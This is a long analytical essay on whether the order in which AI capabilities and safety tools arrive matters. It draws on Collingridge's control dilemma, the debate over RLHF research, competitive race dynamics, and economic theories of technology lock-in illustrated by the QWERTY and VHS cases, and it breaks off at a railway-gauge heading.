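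On the bleak view, lasting use of the tool depends on whether it helps companies compete. If it makes agents cheaper to run, companies will adopt it in 2032 as readily as they would have in 2027. If it slows agents down, they will soon drop it, whenever it arrives. Someone who thinks order decides the outcome would expect a lasting gap between companies that had the tool from the start and those that got it later, because the first group would have built their software and contracts around it. Researchers could test this by comparing industries that got the same safeguard at different times and checking whether the gap between them closes.

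### When a correction comes too late

People who think order matters have a good reply. Even if AI would eventually reach the same place from any starting point, that could take longer than the dangerous period lasts. Suppose that in the bad state there is a constant chance of irreversible harm, at a rate of h a year. The chance that the harm comes before the correction is

h / (h + g)

If h is 1% a year and a correction takes 3 years on average, the chance is about 3%. If a correction takes 20 years on average, the chance rises to about 17%, and if h is also 5% a year, it rises to 50%.

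The reply succeeds logically, because convergence in the long run doesn't make the order unimportant if something irreversible can happen first. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows for such cases. It says that a careless company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy could take civilisation down with it, and that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI so fast that regulators couldn't act until it was too late.

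Slow diffusion doesn't show that the order is unimportant, because safeguards have to diffuse too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They use this example to show why AI will spread slowly, but an inspection tool could be delayed in the same way. The outcome depends on whether the safeguard spreads faster than the danger, which will vary by industry.

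A correction also requires someone who can still make it. Narayanan comes close to saying this in a note from September 2026. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task, and he calls this bottleneck good and essential for staying in control. But he thinks complete recursive self-improvement, or "full RSI", could upset this balance, and he suggests regulating it directly. Branwen's argument gives reason to worry about this, since competitors gain by removing bottlenecks. The hopeful form therefore holds only if the bleak form is wrong about AI research in particular, or if governments step in before the last human checks disappear.

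The reply works differently against the bleak form. If verification tools arrived early enough for competitors to agree to limits and check compliance, they might remove the pressure that supposedly makes order irrelevant. But this works only if the tools can detect violations of the limits competitors most want to break, and if no country already has a lead it refuses to give up.

Apart from the point of logic, the reply mostly turns the dispute into one about facts. Nobody has measured h or g for AI, and people who disagree about order tend to assume very different values. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies one source of the disagreement by comparing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress depends on feedback from real use, so developers would run into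 many failures along the way. If a laboratory can make progress without that feedback, the first serious failure outside it could involve a system already too capable for anyone to correct.

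## The view that order matters but cannot be chosen well

The order in which AI capabilities arrive matters if serious harm can come before a correction. But people can use that fact only if they know which order is safer and have the power to bring it about. The third view is that they lack the knowledge, the power or both.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law professor Edward Parson explains why in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Many effects depend on what people do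 with a technology, so they appear only after it has spread. By then, many people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in effect gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone much. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong. If he is right, it was too early in 2023 to know what to do, and Collingridge would worry that doing it had already become difficult by 2026.

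Societies do sometimes control new technologies, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most clearly, yet Parson calls its safety record a remarkable success. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Nobody could fully calculate the risks in advance, but the reactors were few, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several layers of protection.

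Parson counts AI among the harder cases because it is a loose collection of capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them, so a rule can easily miss its target. But this describes the use of AI better than the training of the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford, so rules about training might work more like rules about reactors. Parson also warns that late regulation, such as the rules on car exhaust, counts as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly before the rules catch up.

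*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That means keeping several technical options available, and choosing small units over large ones and low fixed costs over high ones.

Flexibility often costs more up front because it gives up economies of scale. For example, a hospital group might be able to run all its wards on one AI system for $8 million, but have to pay another $20 million to replace it if it proved unsafe. A set of smaller systems might cost $10 million, with only $2 million to replace a faulty one. The flexible choice is cheaper on average if the chance of needing a replacement is above 1 in 9. The hospital group needs only a rough estimate of that chance to make the choice, and doesn't have to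 predict what will go wrong.

This flexibility is a good response to the lack of knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly favours building oversight into early designs, even for risks that nobody has observed yet, because the chance to set up effective rules may not last. But flexibility takes resources that someone has to provide. Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to it, since rivals tend to perfect the same technology rather than explore alternatives.

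### Safety research that speeds up AI

Even people who know which safety tool they want may be unable to speed it up without speeding up AI too. One long dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge, but OpenAI also used it in ChatGPT.

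Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder problems, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the later catch-up more abrupt. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

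Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Their views moved closer during the exchange, but Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought it forward by closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

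Neither estimate settles whether the work was worthwhile, because the order also depends on how much it sped up safety tools. In the toy model, the tool arrived at a rate of 0.2 a year and dangerous autonomy at 0.4, so the tool had a one-in-three chance of coming first. Raising both rates by the same percentage leaves that chance unchanged. But if research raises the tool's rate by 50% and autonomy's by only 10%, the chance becomes

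0.3 / (0.3 + 0.44) ≈ 41%

Research with both effects therefore improves the order as long as it speeds up the tool by a larger percentage.

Those percentages are hard even for an expert to predict. Christiano had hoped to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a person to judge. He said he had expected interesting results from much smaller models and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. He considered this the strongest argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited and worked on something else.

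Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work achieved nothing, and that otherwise it did harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That's true, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about whether to publish their findings. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that publishing helps interpretability proportionally more than capabilities, because so few people work on it by comparison. A critic replied that "it's all one tech tree". In the critic's view, a tool that explained a game-playing network well enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand would probably also help people build better networks, while a much weaker tool wouldn't speed up AI but wouldn't do much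 for safety either. The critic doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more than capabilities.

The evidence on whether interpretability speeds up AI is mixed. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of several capability advances whose inventors credited interpretability, but none that had contributed to leading models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford defines interpretability more broadly, including informal studies of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text. He says these studies have led to many fundamental improvements.

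Secrecy also makes interpretability tools harder to improve. Software tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things, which is hard to arrange in private. One contributor to the publication debate, quoted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

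### When the better order is unclear

It may not even be clear that good interpretability should come early. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it indefinitely. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. He thinks future interpretability would make such verification possible in principle, because people could read an AGI's goals from its internal workings.

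MacAskill expects some such treaties to appeal to both countries, since they could prevent a war. But a dictator could use the same methods to check that AI police would never rebel, so a tool that guards against accidents could also help make a bad regime permanent.

Nobody knows how these effects compare. In an invented example, if early interpretability cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 5% and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 4%, it lowers the combined risk by 3 percentage points. If it raises the chance of dictatorship to 10% instead, the combined risk rises by 3 points. Developing a safety tool first could therefore increase the total risk even if the tool has every benefit its supporters claim.

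However, the harm depends on decisions that people can still make. Countries could put an end date in an AI-enforced treaty, and MacAskill allows that such treaties needn't last indefinitely. Independent inspectors could have interpretability tools as well as governments. A dictator might also use AI without good interpretability, leaving the world with both a dictatorship and AI that nobody understands. The argument therefore gives more reason to care about who controls interpretability than to delay it.

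### Rivals who won't wait

Even if everyone agreed on the best order, a single developer might not be able to bring it about. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

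To see what one company's restraint could achieve in the toy model, suppose five equally capable companies each reach dangerous autonomy at a rate of 0.08 a year, so that their combined rate is the original 0.4.

| What the companies do | Combined rate | Chance the tool comes first |
|---|---|---|
| All five continue | 0.40 | 33% |
| One stops | 0.32 | 38% |
| One stops and the other four speed up by a quarter | 0.40 | 33% |
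| All five slow down by half | 0.20 | 50% |

In the third row, the same capability arrives first even when one company holds back, but a different company develops it. If the company that stopped was the most careful of the five, the result could be worse than if it had continued.

This argument is also convenient for companies that want to keep developing AI. Anthropic's strategy has been to develop AI carefully and put pressure on rivals to match its practices, which works better when it is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company called for a pause days after it confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics suspect a business strategy.

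A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the problem, because companies that obeyed it wouldn't lose customers to exempt competitors. Amodei now proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead, because leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that well-designed rules often help innovation, but notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to AI. His figures weaken the case for racing, but they also show how quickly a rival could overtake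 a country that slowed down alone, so they support rules that cover both countries more than they support one country slowing down by itself.

Such rules work only if someone can catch people who break them. If a company can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required inspection, and the fine is $80 million, cheating pays unless regulators catch more than five out of eight violations. Between countries, something other than a fine would have to deter cheating. The ability to choose the order of later capabilities may therefore depend on whether verification tools arrive early enough.

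### Whether nobody can choose, or nobody has yet

Giansiracusa, one of the critics quoted in Scientific American, put the chance of a slowdown at zero. *Pacing the Frontier* made a weaker claim, that the world doesn't yet have the tools for a slowdown, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Continued racing among AI companies would be consistent with both claims.

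Predictions would give better evidence of whether researchers know enough to choose the order. Before starting a project, researchers could record how much they expect it to speed up safety and capabilities, and independent reviewers could score the predictions five years later. If experienced researchers did no better than chance, people couldn't choose the order well even with complete control over research. A fair test would need many predictions, including successful ones, so Christiano's mistake about model size isn't enough.

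The most useful evidence on whether people can choose the order in which capabilities arrive would be a rule that covered all the leading developers, had working inspections and still failed to change the order. If governments never pass such a rule, or pass one without inspections and it fails, that will be weak evidence that people cannot choose the order.

Other fields offer some encouragement. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, while they assessed the risks, and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. But Parson explains that control was easier there because public agencies funded much of the research and the scientists formed a small, close network. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, so it would be more telling if several rivals gave up substantial revenue to follow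 a shared limit.

The difference between "cannot" and "not yet" also matters only if there is enough time to act. If a workable agreement would take ten years to negotiate and dangerous autonomy is five years away, people will be too late to choose the order, even if they could have chosen it in principle.

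## How a technology choice becomes fixed, and when that is a mistake

The order of arrival matters much more if poor early choices last. Companies that adopt agents nobody can inspect might replace them as soon as something better appears, or they might keep them for decades. Economists have a theory of when people stay with the technology they happened to choose first, but disagree about how often this leaves people with a worse technology than they could have had.

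### Three conditions for getting stuck

The economic historian Paul David set out three conditions for a technology choice to become fixed in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other, as train wheels have to fit the track. The second is economies of scale, where each user of a technique gains when others use it too. The third is investment that is hard to reverse, such as equipment or training that would be worth little with any other technique.

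Puffert explains how the three conditions work together. Investment that is hard to reverse makes switching expensive. The other two conditions make gradual switching impractical, and a sudden switch needs many people to act at once. Without those two, an outdated machine stays in use only until it wears out.

Suppose a company's payroll agent reads staff records through custom software and sends payments in a format its bank accepts. The company could cancel the agent tomorrow, but any replacement would have to work with the same software and bank. If most other companies use that agent too, accountants will already know how to work with it. The company might then keep the same kind of agent for decades, even if it replaces every part.

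### How chance can pick the winner

These conditions explain why a technology stays dominant, but not how it became dominant. The economist Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if several firms had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Marshall couldn't say which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, addressed this by treating the start as random. He published the best-known version of his model in 1989.

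In the model, people own old machines that break down at different times. When a machine breaks, its owner must immediately choose technology A or B, and then keeps it. Half the owners naturally prefer A and half prefer B. If n_A people have already adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the payoffs might be as follows.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who prefers A | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
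| Owner who prefers B | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

An owner's preference is worth 2 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point. If A has five adopters and B has two, an owner who prefers B gets 13 points from A and 12 from B, so they choose A. A's lead grows to four, which makes A even more attractive to the next owner. Once either technology leads by three, every later owner chooses it.

Before that, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, depending on whose machine breaks next. To an observer who doesn't know the order of the breakdowns, this is like a series of coin tosses. From a tie, it takes an average of 3 × 3 = 9 adopters for one technology to get three ahead, if owners still follow their own preference when the other technology's lead exactly offsets it. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, these indifferent owners choose at random,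 and the average falls to about six.

A's chance of winning depends on its lead.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1 |

When A leads by one, the next adopter either extends the lead to two or restores the tie, so A's chance of winning is the average of 5/6 and 1/2, which is 2/3. The first adopter therefore raises the chosen technology's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, although that person may have gone first only because of a faulty machine. Anyone who adopts after the lead has reached three has no effect on which technology wins.

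Lock-in does not occur if a technology's payoff is unaffected by how many people already use it. Each adopter then follows their own preference, and the market shares tend towards 50:50. Even if the first ten adopters all choose A, its expected share after 1,000 adopters is only 50.5%. Shares also stay close to equal if each technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, because new adopters then favour whichever is behind. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes less attractive as the best dam sites run out.

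Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market despite increasing returns if the gains from wider use run out early enough. In the example, both technologies would survive if earlier adopters could never add more than 1 point in total, because that could not outweigh a preference worth 2 points.

The timing of a policy also matters in the model. Suppose a government pays 1 point to everyone who chooses B. If it does so from the start, A's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it waits until A leads by 50, the payment changes nobody's choice. The government would then have to pay more than 48 points to attract owners who naturally prefer B, and more than 52 to attract everyone. A payment that large would start to drive A out of the market, so a government that wanted to keep both in use would find it hard to set the right amount.

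### When everyone chooses sensibly and the result is worse

In the example so far, neither technology is better for everyone, so it is hard to call the result a mistake. Arthur also gave an example in which all adopters have the same preferences and one technology, B, is clearly better in the long run. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3.

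| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person can get 10 points from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That strengthens the case for A, so everyone who follows chooses it too. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person gets 19 points, but would have got 31 if everyone had chosen B. Chance plays no part. Each person makes the best choice available at the time, but once enough people have adopted A, the group is worse off than it could have been.

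A safety tool that improves only through wide use could lose out in the same way if companies judge it by how well it works today.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that warnings about lock-in combined very different claims. They divided path dependence into three degrees, according to whether the result was a mistake and whether anyone could have avoided it. In the examples below, hypothetical companies choose a format for recording what their agents do.

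| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice lasts, but does no harm | Two formats are equally good, and one becomes standard by chance |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | The standard format later proves useless for inspecting a new kind of agent |
| Third | The choice was bad, people could have known, and a better arrangement was feasible | Engineers know another format is worth the cost of switching, but each company waits for the others |

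Only the third degree is a failure of choice. The second is regrettable, but people could not have avoided it without knowing the future. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a change. If companies would have to spend $50 million to agree on a new format that would save them $40 million, keeping the old format is efficient, even if everyone would have preferred to start with the new one.

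They think third-degree errors are rare because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. In Arthur's second example, if people know the payoffs and expect at least 100 adopters, they can see that B will be better. If each person's payoff keeps rising as others join, it makes sense for everyone to choose B from the start, provided they expect the others to do the same.

Early adopters may never receive the higher payoffs that come later, in which case everyone would rather wait. Arthur explains why anyone goes first by having old machines break down in his model. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that in real markets an owner often pays people to go first, as a landlord might offer low rent to the first shops in a new district. They argue that these payments tend to favour the better technology, because its owner has more to gain.

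Suppose one company owns B and nobody promotes A. The company could pay the first ten adopters 6 points each and the next ten 3 points each, to make up for A's higher payoff. That would cost about 90 points. B would match A for the following ten adopters and then pull ahead, and the company could charge the remaining 70 up to 840 points in total. If A had an owner too, B's owner could still outbid it, because 100 adopters get 1,750 points in total from B and 1,450 from A. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, apparently because they added up eleven groups of ten adopters instead of ten.)

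Laboratory experiments also support their view. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

But a company can't promote the better technology if nobody knows which it is. Puffert says that the cases cited by people who think path dependence matters usually involve poor foresight, and that a market may settle on a technology before anyone knows the long-run payoffs. Robin Cowan modelled one way this can happen. Each trial of a technology improves it and makes people surer of what it can do, so users may stop trying an alternative that would have turned out better. A planner who counted the value of experiments to later users might keep testing both. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that Cowan's model describes an error that somebody could in principle correct.

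### David's reply

David thought this test was much too narrow. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), he pointed out that a third-degree error occurs only when people know they would all gain by changing, even after paying all the costs of organising the change, and still don't do it. Rational people would hardly ever stay in that position, so the finding that such errors are rare follows largely from the definition.

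David used "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a state it can't leave without an outside force, such as a new invention or a change in the law. In an earlier paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail.

David also objected that his critics had left out government. The economist Oliver Williamson had distinguished problems that people can solve by private agreement from those that public authorities can solve. A bad standard may last because no private company can profit from changing it, even though a government could require the change. David accepted that government action might cost more than it was worth, but said that this didn't make it impossible. Liebowitz and Margolis had been more doubtful, and suggested that problems private action can't fix may not be fixable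 at all.

David's strongest objection is that an economist who looks only at the final result will miss much of what an early choice cost. People usually act before a bad choice becomes a disaster. They write patches and retrain staff, and each repair may be cheaper than starting again. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David used the example of the millennium bug, which arose because many programs stored years as two digits. He put the likely cost of fixing it at $300 billion. The economist Deirdre McCloskey replied that this was small on a world scale. David answered that it was about as much as foreigners had invested directly in emerging markets over the previous decade.

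Two-digit years saved computer memory when memory was expensive, so the repair bill doesn't prove that they were a mistake. But the bill shows that a technology that works well today may have cost a great deal to maintain. AI could have similar costs if developers adopt a design that is hard to inspect and then spend years adding monitors and filters to it.

The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis wanted evidence of large, avoidable losses. David argued that under increasing returns, no economic theorem guarantees that the market will find the best technology, so anyone who thinks it has should show it. Both demands are hard to meet because they require estimating how a technology nobody adopted would have developed. David didn't persuade every economist. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, called a later reply by David to his critics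 "surprisingly weak and tentative" and noted that the facts of his examples were in dispute.

David recommended that governments delay commitments that are hard to reverse and pay for better information before the market settles. He did not conclude that they should pick the winning technology. People go without the technology during the delay, but waiting is more worthwhile when new information is arriving quickly and when a wrong choice would be hard to undo.

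### When other people bear the risk

Most of this exchange concerns products that are worse for their users, but the main risks from AI may fall on people who never chose the system. That weakens the argument that errors are rare, which depends on someone being able to profit from correcting them.

Suppose a company would have to spend $2 million to move its agents to a system that outside inspectors can check. The company would save $0.5 million by making fewer mistakes in its own work. The move would also lower the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. Such an accident would cost other people $10 billion, so the lower risk is worth $10 million to them on average. Society would gain $10.5 million for $2 million, but the company would lose $1.5 million, so it doesn't switch.

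The owner of the safer system can't easily solve this. It could offer a discount and hope to recover the money later, but the company would never pay more than $0.5 million for the benefit it receives. The people who would be protected would gain $10 million in total, but each would gain very little, and most won't know about the decision.

Even if the company predicted the risk perfectly, it could still find switching unprofitable. Liebowitz and Margolis define a third-degree error in terms of total social benefit, so they would have to count this as one if a feasible remedy existed. But the remedies they rely on, foresight and ownership, work mainly when the people choosing or selling the technology stand to gain. David made a related point in reply to McCloskey, who had asked why a firm with 3,000 typists hadn't switched to a supposedly better keyboard. He said that what is profitable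 for a firm in its current position can differ from what would be best for society.

If the law made the company pay for all the harm it caused, switching would save it $10.5 million on average, so it would spend the $2 million. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $500 million, an accident costing $10 billion would bankrupt it and leave most of the harm uncompensated. Avoiding a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million is worth only $0.5 million, which brings the company's total gain to $1 million, less than the $2 million switching would cost. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers had inspection tools that showed which systems were safer. Otherwise, a government might have to require the safer system.

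Harm to outsiders would exist even without lock-in, but increasing returns make it harder to correct over time. In Arthur's first example, suppose each use of A causes 5 points of harm to outsiders and B causes none. Adopters' payoffs don't include this harm, so A still wins half the time. If the government charged each adopter of A 5 points from the start, everyone would choose B. If the charge began after A had a lead of 50, it would change nothing. Even a government that counted all the harm might then hesitate to force a change, because the next adopter would lose about 50 points by choosing B and outsiders would gain only 5. The change could still be worthwhile if enough people adopted B later.

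### Two models of delegating to AI

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to people who hand work over to AI. Both present theoretical models, and neither shows that the predicted lock-in has happened.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who either check an AI system's work when necessary or accept it with little scrutiny. Hila assumes that their choices form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, whatever others do, but everyone would be better off if they all checked than if no one did. For example, two colleagues might each get 3 points if both check and 1 point if neither does. If only one checks, that person gets nothing and the other gets 5 points for working faster.

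Hila also changes Arthur's payoff formula. The value of delegating to AI is

U = P / C + rn

where P is the quality of the results, C is the cost of producing them, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what each person gains from every additional user. In Arthur's model the technology never gets worse as more people use it. In Hila's, quality falls once use passes some threshold, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

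Delegation can then keep spreading while the work gets worse. If C is 4, r is 1, and each new user lowers quality by 2 points, each new user still raises the value of delegating by 1 − 2/4, or half a point. But if each new user lowered quality by 6 points, the value would fall by half a point each time, and people would have a growing reason to stop. Lock-in is therefore possible under this formula but not guaranteed. Hila doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

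Hila describes three possible outcomes. In delegation lock-in, careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with everyone else, though this may not last if undetected errors become too common. In a mixed population, a lasting minority keeps checking. In the third, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and record where information came from, and penalize those who don't. Hila expects small groups to agree on careful norms more easily, because their members can talk to each other and have more to lose if someone breaks the agreement.

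Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study what delegation does to a person's own skill. Their model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. One is skill, written θ, and the other is the share of tasks the person gives to AI, written p. They change according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

Here θ_a is the AI's skill, Δ is how fast unused skill fades, and κ is how fast people change their habits. In the first equation, people gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by delegating them. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do.

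People who delegate the same fixed share of their tasks end up at the same skill level, wherever they started. With Δ = 2, delegating half leads to a skill of 1/3, and delegating a fifth leads to 2/3. The starting point matters only when people adjust how much they delegate. Lower skill then makes AI look more attractive, so they delegate more and lose more skill. People end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

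With the paper's default values, the AI's skill is 0.5. A person who also starts at 0.5 keeps their skill if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and eventually loses it if they delegate more. Two equally skilled colleagues who start at 30% and 36% would therefore end up at opposite extremes. Order matters here because practicing independently before using AI can put someone on the safer side of that threshold.

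Better AI makes the skill loss more likely. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the person who starts at 0.5 must begin by delegating less than about 3% of their tasks to avoid the loss. Better AI can also hide the loss for longer. Someone less skilled than the AI may do better work at first by delegating, but they eventually fall behind where they would have been without it.

That last result assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any AI that isn't. But AI already does some tasks better than most people ever will. Delegating those tasks may give better results permanently, and losing the skill would matter mainly if people needed it to check the AI's work.

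Huang and Vishnoi found that the two outcomes remained under other assumptions, including several separate skills and learning from the AI's answers. They support many of these versions with simulations instead of full proofs. They chose their equations partly because they were easier to analyse, and didn't fit them to data on real people. They suggest a test in which researchers would regularly give people tasks to do without AI, estimate where the dividing line lies, and see whether people who start on opposite sides of it diverge.

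The two models suggest different remedies. Someone who loses a valuable skill suffers much of the harm themselves, so they or their employer have a reason to pay for practice once they notice the problem. In Hila's model, much of the benefit of checking goes to other people, so someone may keep delegating even if they fully understand the problem.

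## What past contests between technical standards show

Economists have mostly tested their theories of lock-in on the same few old contests between technical standards. The details useful for thinking about AI safety are whether people knew of a better option, how hard it would have been to switch, and what eventually ended the early standard's use.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David's 1985 article made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, who patented his typewriter in 1868, tried several layouts with his partners, partly to stop the keys from jamming. In David's account, which Puffert summarises, QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals taught eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. The layout stayed in use even though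 later typewriters no longer had the same jamming problem.

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard layout in 1936. The evidence on whether it was better comes largely from two small government studies, which reached opposite conclusions.

In the first study, from 1944, the US Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%, from 29 words a minute. By the Navy's figures, switching would pay for itself within ten days of the end of training.

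In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that the report on the Navy's study didn't explain how the Navy chose either group of typists. The study also measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Correcting this would shrink Dvorak's advantage, though it might not remove it. According to a later researcher, Dvorak ran the experiment himself, and he owned the patent on the keyboard.

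That researcher was Earle Strong, who carried out the second study for the US government in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Dvorak's supporters later accused him of bias and complained that he had destroyed his raw data. His study was also designed to test whether an employer should retrain experienced typists, not which layout a beginner should learn.

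Other estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert cites ergonomic studies that put it at 2–6% at most, and design researcher Donald Norman's estimate of about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and then cuts four hours of daily typing by 5%, it saves 12 minutes a day, so recovering the 100 hours takes 500 working days, or about two years. At 10% it takes about a year. An employer might reasonably refuse to pay for the retraining, since the typist could leave before then.

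*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. It also showed that QWERTY had serious competitors, and that typists won contests on machines with other layouts. But Puffert notes that the paper never dealt with David's argument about typing schools. It suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that they did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. QWERTY may therefore have won partly by luck and lasted for 150 years while doing its users very little harm.

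### VHS and Betamax

The first standard to launch does not always win. Sony launched Betamax, a video recording system, in 1975, about a year before JVC launched VHS, but VHS had won by the mid-1980s.

The first Betamax cassettes recorded for one hour and the first VHS cassettes for two. In the early years, a Betamax cassette couldn't hold a full American football game, which mattered to many customers. JVC also shared VHS with several large manufacturers, whereas Sony started without major partners for Betamax.

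Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that VHS already had a strong lead over Betamax before video rentals began to favour it. Manufacturers and shops had backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it and expected it to win. Rental shops then stocked more films for VHS because it had more users. Arthur had suggested that this decided the contest. It came too late to create VHS's lead, but it helps to explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping a small share of the market.

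Liebowitz and Margolis gave substantial evidence that Betamax wasn't a better system than VHS for home users, though people often say the worse product won because they believe Betamax had a better picture. DVDs later replaced VHS, and manufacturers avoided a similar contest over DVDs by agreeing on a format in advance.

A safety tool could also arrive second and still win if it offers something buyers notice, as VHS did against Betamax with its longer recording time. But a lower chance of harming strangers usually isn't easy for buyers to notice.

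### Railway gauge

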